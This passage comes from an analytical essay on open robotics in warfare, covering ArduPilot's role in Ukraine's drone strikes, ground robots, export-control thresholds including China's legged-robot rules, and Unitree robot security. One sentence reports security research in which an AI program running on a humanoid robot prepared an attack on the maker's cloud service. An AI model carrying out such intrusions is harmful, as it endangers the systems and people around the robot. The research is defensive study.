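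Unfamiliar places are harder still. Robert Griffin, a robotics researcher at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, gives the example of a robot jumping through a window into a building it has never seen, landing on uneven ground and having to start work at once. He told the BBC that current autonomous systems "don't know how to handle open-ended uncertainty yet". Soldiers could also defeat these systems by behaving in unusual ways.

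Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, argues that civilians who grow used to humanoids in daily life could fail to recognise a dangerous one. She also objects that lethal autonomous weapons make it easier to go to war and harder to tell who is responsible for deaths. LeBlanc sees "a moral imperative" to send robots instead of soldiers. His argument is strongest for jobs such as fetching supplies under fire, but those jobs rarely need a human shape. A quadruped or tracked vehicle with an arm could open many of the doors in its way without having to balance on two feet.

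## How much danger does open robotics add?

Open robotics software makes some harmful projects cheaper and faster, but how much danger it adds depends on what the user could have done without it. A major army can buy similar software, and an armed group can usually do more damage with a cheap aerial drone than with a ground robot. Smaller states probably gain the most, but Ukraine, the best-documented case, has gained much more from open software in the air than on the ground.

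### The marginal-risk test

Researchers who study open AI models call this comparison marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models create, compared with closed models or older technology. For robots, the test is what a user can do with open robotics that it could not do as cheaply without it:

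marginal risk = expected harm with open robotics − expected harm with the next-best option

The next-best option may be a commercial product, code that the user writes itself, or a different weapon altogether.

Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis into six steps. An analyst first names the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the open technology. The analyst next looks for evidence that the technology increases the risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

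They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images, because open models made it much easier for people without technical skills to target a specific person.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that the test does not weigh the benefits of openness or cover unforeseen dangers. A comparison made on the day of release also cannot show how much harm will follow, because users keep modifying what they have downloaded, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. It adds that most evaluations of AI models still do not systematically compare them with existing tools.

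There is even less evidence for robotics. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, argue that openness lowers barriers for armies and armed groups. Their examples include ROS-M and Betaflight, an open flight-control program that Ukrainian drone makers use widely. These examples show that open software has military uses, but not how much longer the same work would have taken without it. Righetti and Boulanin propose a systematic record of real cases, which would help to fill that gap. They also expect the risk to vary with the type of work. In their view, a tested, documented software package is easier to misuse than a theoretical paper, and research on swarms offers more opportunities for misuse than research on surgical robots.

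### ArduPilot and the attack of June 2025

The closest precedent is ArduPilot, the open-source autopilot that also flew the US Navy university's fifty aircraft. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked four Russian air bases with small drones (Center for Strategic and International Studies, *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*). The drones relied on ArduPilot for navigation (Chatham House, 2025, *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare*). President Zelensky reportedly suggested that they had destroyed up to 40 bombers, while the United States estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed (Hamill, 2025, *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare*).

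ArduPilot's creators were surprised by its use in a Ukrainian drone attack, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. Chris Anderson wrote, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy," and Jason Short wrote, "I just wanted to make flying robots."

The developers had tried to keep their work out of wars. Their code of conduct, ArduPilot (2018), commits them not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization" of systems that use the software. The project can reject code and ban contributors who break this rule. It bars AI assistants that contribute code from writing anything that supports weaponisation. But it has no power over someone who already has a copy. A team member wrote in a discussion on the project's forum, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, that the developers could do little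 except refuse to support or advertise armed versions, and that people had used ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts.

Both sides in a war can download the same software. IndraStra's *ArduPilot* (2025), a weak source, reports that Russia has used the software too. Amanda Brock, who heads the British open-source body OpenUK, told Hamill that restricting open source because of the attack would be like banning knives after a stabbing. Her comparison is a fair warning about the drawbacks of a ban, but it doesn't show how much ArduPilot contributed.

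ArduPilot probably contributed less to the operation than the headlines implied. It saved Ukraine the work of writing and testing an autopilot, but the country made about two million drones in 2024 and could have used other flight software. The operation also took 18 months of secret planning. An armed group can download the same autopilot in minutes, but it would still lack a national intelligence service to plan and carry out such an attack.

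ArduPilot also has a version called Rover for ground vehicles, boats and even walking robots, which can carry out planned missions without a driver. Travelling between the planned points is the hard part, because a ground robot has to deal with craters, mud and rubble, while an aircraft usually has a clear path. In 2025 Ukrainian companies had barely explored autonomous navigation on the ground, though it was already guiding drones in the air, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

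The gap has since narrowed. In November 2026 a Ukrainian ground robot drove almost 20 kilometres without anyone steering it, as Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*. Its crew had scanned the route beforehand, so the method suits repeated supply runs better than an advance into unfamiliar territory.

ArduPilot's history is a better guide to the control of ground robot software than to its capability. Anyone assessing ArduPilot at its launch would have compared it with other hobby autopilots, and would hardly have considered its use in an attack on strategic bombers 18 years later. Developers of ground robot software will find it just as hard to foresee how their software will be used or to withdraw it.

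### A major army

Open robotics gives a major army convenience and engineers who already know the software, but it could build robots without either. The United States committed more than $115 million to ground robot programmes in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*. The US Army replaced its own ROS-based library by hiring commercial suppliers. Losing access to ROS would delay some of its projects and raise their cost.

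The remaining difficulties have little to do with access to code. American forces have long struggled with depth perception and communications when driving ground robots, according to *Networked for War*, from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. Operators have to judge uneven ground from a video feed. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, adds that two earlier American programmes stalled over cost or survivability.

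Russia's experience also suggests that robots have changed a large army's supply system only slightly. Its defence minister said that all-terrain vehicles and robots in the air and on the ground delivered more than 12,000 tonnes of cargo in 2025. European Security & Defence's *The Emerging Role of UGVs* (2026) puts this as equivalent to about 0.2% of the 8 million tonnes that Russian forces moved for the war in 2024. Ground robots carried only part of the 2025 cargo. But tonnage understates their value, because the last few kilometres to the front are the most dangerous. Vivdych reports Ukraine's claim that robot losses have forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs.

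### A smaller state

Open software has clearly saved Ukraine time and money. Its engineers adapt free computer-vision programs instead of writing their own, and low cost matters because they expect to lose the drones. Breaking Defense (2025), citing CSIS research, reports that most of the algorithms that guide Ukrainian drones on their final approach derive from free open-source models. One company sells a guidance module for about $50 to $100. CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. These findings are the best evidence that open software can change a war, but CSIS relied heavily on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and the figures are for aircraft.

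Ukraine's achievement with ground robots has been mainly in production and organisation. Its orders for them passed 22,000 between January and July 2026, according to UNITED24 Media, and common standards let robots from its many manufacturers work increasingly as a single fleet. It also opened schools for operators and arranged repairs near the front. People still drive most of the robots remotely. Bidochko cites an estimate by the chief executive of Ark Robotics that at most 1% of the technology used in combat is truly autonomous.

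Free software also does little to reduce losses. One Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions ground robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. At that rate, a unit needs an average of five attempts for each delivery. Aerial drones are often the better choice, and heavy ones already bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some front-line positions. Another small state could copy the code immediately but would need years to build the factories, schools and repair teams.

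### An armed group

Righetti and Boulanin warn that home-made mobile weapons, built from open designs and ordinary commercial parts, are within reach of "any motivated individual or group". They contrast these weapons with nuclear and biological ones, which only a few well-resourced actors can produce. The warning is well founded for aircraft. Commercial components and open-source knowledge have helped armed groups in Myanmar adopt aerial drones quickly, according to *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute. Lawfare describes a sustained drone campaign by JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, against targets in Burkina Faso, Mali and Togo.

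These cases are weak evidence about ground robots. A group could buy a robot dog cheaply, but analysts told Kharon that such machines probably have limited battlefield use for now. An aerial drone is faster and can fly over walls and ditches. It also comes with working flight software, so a group may not need open code. Open software matters more to a group that wants to build its own aircraft or escape a manufacturer's built-in limits.

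Open ground robotics therefore adds little to the danger that most armed groups pose today. It could add more if robot foundation models become reliable. Righetti and Boulanin expect general-purpose models to need less engineering before someone can misuse them. Models that fail at more than half of unfamiliar household tasks are not yet reliable.

### Fighting inside buildings

Comparing ground robots with aerial drones misses some dangers, because a ground robot can stay in one place for weeks and might eventually search a house. Armed ground robots already fight outdoors. The Modern War Institute reports that one held a position for over a month. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (April 2026) calls the capture a milestone but warns against over-interpreting it. In November Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones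 defeated them. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks a later attempt might get through because Ukraine is building so many robots.

Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear buildings, according to the Lowy Institute, and RAND points out that infantry can climb and jump in ways that robots cannot match. Claims that robots will fight from room to room are therefore forecasts. The argument that they would spare civilians, because an operator in no danger can hold fire, is also a forecast. An operator who cannot see the room clearly could just as easily mistake a resident for a soldier.

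The OECD also classifies the trials of Phantom humanoids in Ukraine as a hazard, meaning that harm is plausible but nobody has reported any. The entry in its database of AI incidents, *Deployment of AI-Powered Humanoid Soldier Robots in Ukraine*, contains AI-generated text.

### Repression

A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs police or soldiers who will obey, and some may refuse to shoot. Armed robots could weaken that check. This is a reasonable worry, but still a forecast. Righetti and Boulanin name surveillance among the possible misuses of open robotics, but the cases they document involve armies and armed groups.

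The number of operators matters most. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally requires another operator, so a government with a thousand robots would still need hundreds of people willing to use them. Those people would be farther from the crowd, which might make them more likely to obey. The need for willing operators would be a much weaker check on the government if one loyal person could direct a hundred robots, and armies are working towards software that lets one person supervise several machines.

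Open software would add to this danger mainly by lowering the price of robots. A government that can pay for riot police can usually buy robots that run closed software, and it can watch a crowd with fixed cameras or aerial drones.

### A lower political cost of using force

Leaders may go to war more readily if they expect few of their own soldiers to die. The Australian Army Research Centre describes drones as a way to kill "at no risk to the operator", and The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* quotes a remark about the machines there that "we don't need to feel for them". The remark shows why the machines appeal, but it is an anecdote about equipment and isn't evidence of how governments decide to fight.

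Ukraine's experience cannot settle the question, because the country was defending itself long before it had a large robot fleet. Missiles and aerial drones already let governments strike without risking a pilot, so ground robots would add most where a government wants to hold territory, but holding territory with robots still takes people. Bidochko notes that an army fighting abroad would have to bring its own spares, repair teams and communications, and the people doing this work would be exposed to attack.

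Robots could also make some wars less likely. If a small country can defend its border with fewer soldiers, a larger neighbour has less reason to expect an easy victory. Both predictions are plausible, but there isn't good evidence for either yet.

### Responsibility for a robot's mistake

If a robot kills a civilian, the operator, the commander, the manufacturer or a volunteer who wrote a faulty module years earlier could have caused the death. Openness increases the number of people who may have contributed. Kapoor and colleagues found that the division of responsibility between developers and users of open AI models was unclear and lacked established norms. ArduPilot's developers warn that their software is not certified for uses in which it controls human lives, but this warning does not settle who is responsible if someone is killed.

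This argument depends less on forecasts than the others do, because the legal gaps already exist. CSIS found that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and agreed on some general principles in 2019, but they remain divided over what to prohibit.

This objection is weaker for robots under remote control, because a person chooses to fire, and the video and control records may give investigators better evidence than they would have after an ordinary firefight. CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces still have people decide whether to engage a target. But if software acts after the link has failed, the person who gave the order can no longer stop it, and the objection is harder to answer.

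### Evacuation and mine clearance

The evidence that ground robots save lives is more direct than the evidence for most of these dangers. One Ukrainian soldier was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him were destroyed, and the seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre mission. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, another robot spent 12 hours retrieving a casualty over a route commanders considered too dangerous for a conventional vehicle. Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers. About 19 in 20 of the brigade's robot tasks are logistics or evacuation.

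The total number of lives saved is much less certain. In 2024, the Ukrainian General Staff used a model to estimate that systematic use of ground robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30%. This was a projection specific to Ukraine's war, made before the fleet reached its present size.

The case for using robots to clear mines is equally strong, because an explosion may destroy a machine instead of killing a team of people. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* reports that AI-enabled ground vehicles make the work more efficient. RAND lists both mine clearance and mine laying among the robots' extensive uses but gives no figures for either.

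The marginal test applies to these benefits as well. Open autonomy software contributes little to remotely driven robots, whether they shoot or rescue soldiers, and most of the robots that rescue soldiers are remotely driven. Its contribution to both uses will grow as the robots begin to drive themselves.

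## What do export controls on robots cover?

The international control lists cover robots built for a few extreme settings, such as munitions plants and nuclear sites, and an ordinary robot dog meets none of their criteria. China's new rules, which take effect on 29 December 2026, cover robots with four or more legs that are heavy, fast, agile or rugged enough to be useful to an army. The rules exempt finished humanoids. They also do not cover wheeled and tracked vehicles, which do most of the work done by ground robots in Ukraine.

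### Munitions plants, radiation and the edge of space

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use items. The United States, Japan, Russia and most European countries belong to it, but China does not. Members agree changes to a dual-use list and a munitions list by consensus, usually once a year, and each then writes the changes into its own law. The current lists include the changes from December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*.

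Entry 2.B.7 of the dual-use list covers robots with any one of three features. The American version, 2B007 in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), covers robots specially designed to meet safety standards for places where munitions could explode, with an exception for paint-spraying booths. It also covers robots that can withstand more than 5,000 grays of radiation, about a thousand times the dose that would kill a person, and robots specially designed to work above 30,000 metres, roughly three times as high as airliners fly. Controllers, grippers and tools specially designed for such robots also need a licence.

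The European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) implements the Wassenaar controls, along with those of three other groups that cover missiles and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its robot entry has the same number and the same three criteria as the American one. Both lists have a separate entry, 2B207, for robots that handle high explosives, because these robots are useful in making nuclear weapons.

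The Wassenaar munitions list deals with military robots more directly. Item 17 covers robots specially designed for military use, robots rated to survive an electromagnetic pulse, and some robots whose hydraulic lines can resist shell fragments. Item 6 covers ground vehicles specially designed or modified for military use. The European Union's military list uses the same numbering, while the United States divides control of these items between the State and Commerce Departments. A robot dog that leaves the factory with a rifle mount would probably need a licence as military equipment, but the same robot without the mount probably would not.

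### Why most robot dogs fall outside

A commercial quadruped that inspects pipes or carries tools doesn't need to withstand a nuclear accident or work in the stratosphere. These lists also use "robot" more narrowly than everyday speech does. The Wassenaar and US definitions cover a programmable mechanism that can position materials, parts or tools in three-dimensional space. A quadruped with an arm on its back fits that description fairly well, but one without an arm may not count as a robot.

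The control lists used to include a criterion closer to what modern legged robots can do. Entry 2.B.7 covered robots that could process full three-dimensional images in real time and use the result to write or change their own programs. Wassenaar members dropped this criterion in December 2017, and the United States followed in October 2018. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained the change in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018), citing "insufficient connection to military capabilities". It expected little effect on the number of licence applications.

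That reason is weaker now. A quadruped that builds a height map and chooses its steps accordingly does something close to what the old criterion described, and armies have since sent such robots into tunnels and buildings. But the criterion would have been a poor way to control them, because three-dimensional vision is now common in warehouses and even in household robots. A licence requirement based on it would have covered much civilian trade.

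A weaker US entry, 2B997, still covers robots that use real-time sensor feedback to generate or modify their programs. It applies only for anti-terrorism reasons, so exports to most countries do not need a licence under it. End-use controls, such as the Entity List, can also apply to an unlisted robot.

### Cameras and navigation sensors

Export controls may be easier to apply to a robot's parts than to the whole robot. Unitree advertises infrared scanning as a use of its B2 industrial quadruped, and thermal cameras have long been on the Wassenaar control list because soldiers use them to see at night. The list exempts some uncooled cameras that produce no more than nine images a second. That rate is enough to find an overheating transformer, but it makes a running person hard to follow.

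The list also covers inertial navigation equipment, which works out a vehicle's position from its own movements, if the error grows by no more than 0.8 nautical miles (about 1.5 kilometres) an hour without outside help. The motion sensor in a small quadruped is far less accurate, because the robot needs it mainly for balance. An army that expected the enemy to jam satellite positioning would want a better sensor, which might need a licence. Some frequency-hopping radios are on the list too.

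A controlled part can also make the whole robot subject to export controls. Under a general note in the EU list, exporters may not avoid a control by putting a controlled part into uncontrolled goods if the part is the principal element of those goods and can feasibly be removed. A $1,600 robot with a much more expensive thermal camera on its back might well meet this test. But a buyer can avoid this control by importing the robot without the camera and getting the camera elsewhere.

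### The American review of 2018

In November 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for public comments on 14 areas of "emerging technology" that might need new controls, because Congress had ordered it that year to identify such technologies. One area was robotics, and the bureau's examples were micro-drones and micro-robots, swarming technology, self-assembling robots, molecular robots, "robot compilers" and "smart dust" (tiny wireless sensors). The bureau did not mention quadrupeds. It had removed the criterion for three-dimensional vision four weeks earlier.

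No general control on robotics followed, though the bureau later introduced narrower controls in other fields, such as one on software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. The American entry for robots still has only the three criteria for explosive munitions environments, radiation and altitude.

### China's Announcement No. 63

On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and its customs administration published Announcement No. 63, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. From 29 December, exporters will need a licence from the ministry for certain legged robots and for powerful joints made for them. The announcement also covers software and technology for every type of legged robot, including humanoids.

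The announcement does not ban exports. In Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that armies could use the items for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that China would approve applications that met its requirements. China gave advance notice to the countries with which it holds export-control talks.

Gao Junyao, a robotics researcher at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told China National Radio that quadrupeds cross grass, sand, rubble and snow better than wheeled or tracked robots and can carry guns or explosives. He said cheap ones could also attack in large groups. In his view, the export-control thresholds apply only to high-performance machines.

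Entry 2B905.a covers legged robots, which walk on feet, and wheel-legged robots, which have wheels at the ends of their legs so that they can roll on smooth ground and step over obstacles. A robot needs a licence if it meets any one of the seven criteria.

| Criterion | Legged robot | Wheel-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight | At least 80 kg with battery at rated load, or at least 65 kg without battery | Same |
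| Stable operation | At 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below | Same |
| Communications | Radio or satellite | Same |
| Maximum speed | At least 20 km/h | At least 25 km/h |
| Maximum range | At least 15 km | At least 25 km |
| Maximum jump length | At least 60 cm | At least 100 cm |
| Maximum climbing height | At least 30 cm | At least 80 cm |

The wheel-legged thresholds are higher because wheels make it much easier to travel fast and far. The Associated Press' *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026) shortens the name of this class to "wheeled robots", which makes the class sound much larger than it is. Under the official definition, a legged robot uses at least one leg to move, so a four-wheeled supply vehicle with no legs does not qualify.

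The criteria describe a machine that could carry a load a long way, in bad weather and over rough ground. They have no direct connection to weapons. They are a sensible way to tell a useful military robot from a toy, but they will also cover capable civilian machines. The American quadruped Spot, for example, can climb a step of 300 millimetres, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Government & Public Safety Kit* (2023). That equals the Chinese climbing threshold, so a Chinese company would need a licence to export an identical machine, even though it moves at only 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walking pace.

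### Powerful joints

Entry 2B905.b covers integrated joints, the drive modules that combine a motor, gearing, a position sensor and electronics to move one joint of a robot. A joint must meet two criteria at once. Its maximum torque, or turning force, must exceed 200 newton-metres, and its torque density, the maximum torque divided by the weight of the joint, must exceed 100 newton-metres per kilogram:

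τ_max > 200 N·m and τ_max / m > 100 N·m/kg

where τ_max is the maximum torque and m the mass of the joint. A joint that produces 300 newton-metres therefore meets both criteria only if it weighs less than 3 kilograms. The second criterion leaves out heavy industrial drives, which may be very strong but would weigh down a robot's legs.

The official text controls only joints that meet both criteria. STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, reports that meeting either one is enough. That would make the control far broader, covering small, light joints with little torque as well as strong, heavy ones.

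The joint must also be specially designed for a robot controlled under 2B905.a. A joint for a humanoid can have the same torque and weight as a controlled joint and still fall outside the entry. A joint used in both kinds of robot will be harder to classify, because the announcement does not define "specially designed".

### The exemption for humanoids

A note to 2B905.a exempts robots with one or two legs unless they can be assembled into a controlled robot. This condition appears aimed at modular machines, such as two-legged units that lock together to form a quadruped. An ordinary humanoid can't be combined this way, so the note exempts it whatever its weight, speed or range.

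Some press reports missed the exemption for humanoids, which would cover even an 80-kilogram Chinese model. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) describes Unitree's small R1 humanoid as "well under the weight limit", which implies that a heavier humanoid could exceed it. The article says its writers had not seen the full list of controlled items. *China will require licences to export advanced legged robots from December* (Stan, 2026) describes the exemption correctly.

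The Associated Press attributes the exemption to humanoids' limited military potential. Their record in Ukraine supports that judgement, although some PLA researchers expect them to be more useful. Humanoids are also a promising export for Chinese companies. This may have influenced the decision, but the ministry has not said so.

It is unclear whether the note exempts robots that balance on two legs ending in wheels. The Chinese text exempts "single-footed or two-footed" robots, and a wheel may not count as a foot. The purpose of the exemption suggests that it does, but an exporter would be wise to check with the authorities. Chinese law lets companies ask them whether an item is controlled and requires a prompt answer.

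### A small and a large quadruped

Two Unitree robots illustrate how the criteria apply. The Go2 weighs about 15 kilograms and the B2 about 60. The Go2 figures below come from Unitree's *New Creature of Embodied AI* and cover the fastest and longest-lasting versions. The B2 figures come from the company's page for that robot.

| Criterion for a legged robot | Go2 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 kg with battery at rated load, or 65 kg without battery | Not met: about 15 kg, or 23 kg with a typical load | Unclear: about 60 kg, or 100 kg with a 40 kg load |
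| 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | No published figure | Met: −20 to 55°C |
| Radio or satellite communications | Unclear: Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 4G | Unclear: no radio in the published specifications |
| 20 km/h | Not met: about 18 km/h in the laboratory | Met in special configurations: over 21.6 km/h |
| 15 km range | No published figure | Met: over 20 km without a load |
| 60 cm jump | No published figure | Met: over 160 cm |
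| 30 cm climb | Not met: about 16 cm | Met: 40 cm |

The B2 clearly needs a licence. By Unitree's figures, it meets the temperature, range, jumping and climbing criteria, and any one of them would be enough. It only just meets the temperature criterion, because the threshold is "55°C or above" and Unitree rates the robot to exactly 55°C.

The weight criterion is ambiguous because the announcement refers to the total weight "at rated load", a phrase that most English summaries leave out. If the load counts, the B2 reaches the 80-kilogram threshold with only 20 kilograms on its back, and Unitree says it can walk with more than 40. If the phrase refers only to the machine as the manufacturer has equipped it, the B2 stays well below that threshold. The battery weighs 12.2 kilograms, according to Weston Robot's *B2 Robot Dog* (2024). Without it, the robot weighs about 48 kilograms, which is also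 below the alternative threshold of 65.

The Go2 is probably below the thresholds, but its published specifications are not enough to confirm this. Range is the most doubtful criterion. Unitree gives a battery life of two to four hours for the version with the largest battery. To cover 15 kilometres in four hours, the robot would have to average 3.75 kilometres an hour, slower than most people walk. Whether it can sustain that speed depends on the ground and the load. The jumping criterion is also uncertain, because 60 centimetres is less than the length of the robot's body.

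Unitree will presumably measure these values before it exports the Go2 under the new rules. Tian Feng, a technology analyst, told STAR Market Daily that the policy would affect heavy-duty and high-performance robot dogs but not light recreational products. If he is right, the hardware control will still not apply to the Go2, although the PLA has already filmed one firing a rifle. The rules would then cover the robots most useful to an army on long missions but not the cheapest ones that soldiers can arm.

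The Go2's strongest joint produces about 45 newton-metres, less than a quarter of the torque threshold. The B2's produces about 360, so it would also exceed the torque-density threshold if the joint weighed less than 3.6 kilograms, but Unitree does not publish the joint's weight.

The second set of thresholds applies to the B2-W, a wheel-legged version. Unitree gives a maximum wheel speed of 57 radians per second and a wheel diameter of 225 millimetres, which works out at about 23 kilometres an hour, just under the limit of 25. But the company also claims a range of 50 kilometres with a 40-kilogram load, twice the threshold, and an upper temperature limit of 55°C. The B2-W therefore still needs a licence.

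### What counts as radio communication?

The communications criterion is the least clear of the seven. Read literally, "radio" would include Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 4G, which all use radio waves. Nearly every commercial robot dog has at least one of these, so nearly every one would need a licence, whether or not it met any of the other six criteria.

A narrower reading is much more likely, because the Chinese word in the announcement, *diantai*, usually means a radio set or radio station rather than radio waves in general. A dedicated radio set can control a robot over several kilometres without any local network, which is what an army needs at the front. In the reporting so far, neither Gao nor Tian expected the rules to cover ordinary light robots, which also supports the narrower reading.

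Even then, 4G is a difficult case. It lets an operator control a robot from another city if there is mobile coverage, so it can be more useful to an army than short-range radio. Unitree already limits where it works. Outside mainland China, the Go2's 4G connection works in some parts of Asia and in 43 European countries, but not in Ukraine. A licensing rule could take such limits into account, but the announcement doesn't mention mobile networks.

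The Go2's 4G module includes GPS, and it is similarly unclear whether this counts as satellite communication. It should not, because a GPS receiver only receives signals from satellites and cannot send messages through them. The ministry could remove most of this uncertainty with a short technical note, like the ones it provides for "legged robot" and "integrated joint".

A criterion based on capability would still have to deal with equipment that the buyer adds later. The B2 has four Ethernet ports, and a customer could plug a long-range radio into one of them after delivery. The criterion becomes very broad again if "capability" includes anything the robot could support, but if it includes only the equipment supplied with the robot, an exporter can avoid the criterion by leaving the radio out.

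### Designing just below a threshold

Any fixed threshold gives manufacturers a reason to keep their robots just below it. Licences take time, and foreign customers may prefer a supplier that doesn't need one. Unitree earned 43.65% of its revenue abroad in 2025, according to STAR Market Daily. Stan reports that Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2% after the announcement.

A manufacturer can change some ratings without changing the robot. Unitree could rate its B2 for use up to 54°C instead of 55°C. It could also limit the speed in software, as already happens. Unitree's figure of more than 6 metres per second applies to special configurations, and the company says it limits the speed in practice. Weston Robot, which supplies the B2, lists its speed as 3.5 metres per second, "Limited for safety purposes", and its maximum step height as under 25 centimetres instead of 40.

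By Weston Robot's figures, the B2 would no longer meet the speed and climbing criteria. It would still need a licence, because its listed jump of more than 1.6 metres and its operating temperature both meet the thresholds. Any one of the seven criteria is enough to require a licence, so large robots are difficult to redesign around the rules. A smaller robot that exceeds only one threshold would be much easier to adjust.

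The announcement sets limits on "maximum" performance but does not describe a test. It doesn't specify the surface, load or battery charge, or whether a software limit counts. A speed limit in software should make no difference if "maximum" means what the hardware can do. If it means what the robot can do when it leaves the factory, a buyer who can command the joints directly could train a new walking policy and recover some of the speed or jumping ability that the software had restricted.

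A manufacturer could also get around the range limit by exporting the robot with a smaller battery and leaving the customer to find a larger one. The standard Go2 battery, for example, holds 8,000 milliamp-hours and the long-endurance one 15,000.

The control on joints has a similar weakness. An engineer could avoid it by making a 360-newton-metre joint slightly heavier, so that its torque density falls to 100. And if a manufacturer brings a robot below the thresholds, its joints no longer count as specially designed for a controlled robot, however powerful they are.

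Some redesigns would serve the control's purpose. A robot that cannot climb a 30-centimetre obstacle or walk 15 kilometres is less useful on a battlefield, so exporting more of them does little harm. Redesigns are a problem only when the buyer can restore the missing ability.

The announcement partly addresses this by requiring a declaration. An exporter must mark controlled goods as dual-use items on the customs form and give their control code. If the goods are not controlled but come close to the thresholds, the exporter must say so and state the actual specifications. Customs officers can question a declaration that looks incomplete or inaccurate, and will hold the shipment until they have an answer. Chinese customs had already added two fields for restricted goods to its export forms in April 2026, according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin.

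A robot rated at 54°C would probably have to go through this procedure, and a Go2 with a top speed of 18 kilometres an hour might too. The announcement does not define "close", so exporters will have to guess or declare more than they need to. The declared figures should still help the authorities notice when many robots fall just under one limit. Checking whether the figures are true is harder, because an officer can weigh a robot at the port but would need a proper test to measure its range or how it performs at 55°C.

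## Why do governments keep foreign robots out of their own markets?

Governments restrict foreign robots partly because a robot with cameras and an internet connection could be used to spy on its owner or be controlled by someone else, and partly to protect domestic manufacturers. In the summer of 2026, the United States barred most new foreign models of mobile robots from its market and put Unitree on a list of companies it links to the Chinese military. These measures may reduce the risk to American homes and factories, but they do little to stop a foreign army from acquiring robots.

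### What robots send to their makers

A mobile robot uses cameras or LiDAR to find its way, and it often stores a map of the building it works in. It usually has a connection through which the manufacturer installs new software. That connection can also carry data out and commands in without the owner noticing.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found that a Unitree G1 humanoid sent sensor readings and reports on its software to two outside servers every five minutes, without notifying the operator. The servers were on Chinese networks, according to *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025). The robot opened its connections within seconds of starting up and could also receive updates and commands. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concluded that the transfers broke European data-protection law, which requires companies to have a legal basis for collecting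 personal data and to tell people about it.

Some of this traffic may be routine. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of robot-dog security, lists the G1's data as including joint positions, battery level and motion-sensor readings, which help a manufacturer diagnose faults. It also lists repeated audio recordings, which are much harder to justify. The tests showed what left the robot, but not whether anyone in China listened to the recordings. The results apply to the software as it was in September 2025, and Unitree can change it with an update.

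Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found weaknesses in Unitree's own encryption, yet they called the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. If they are right, many other robots are probably easier to break into. In another test, an AI program running on the G1 gathered information and prepared an attack on Unitree's cloud service. An intruder could use a robot in a similar way against other computers in the building where it works.

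Security varies a lot between manufacturers, largely because of differences in price, how they deliver updates, and whether they sell to companies or consumers. The survey compares six quadrupeds and describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as the usual benchmark. Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs share their built-in software design, Bluetooth set-up and cloud service with the G1 humanoid, so the findings on the G1 are relevant to them too.

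A flaw discovered in 2026 exposed the camera feeds and indoor maps of thousands of household robots, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. The US government later cited this case as evidence for its ban.

### An army with someone else's robot

A robot that records sound and maps rooms is a bigger security risk in a barracks than in a living room. The US Marines took little risk when they fired a rocket from what appeared to be a Go1 in the desert, but letting the same robot patrol a headquarters while connected to the internet would be much riskier.

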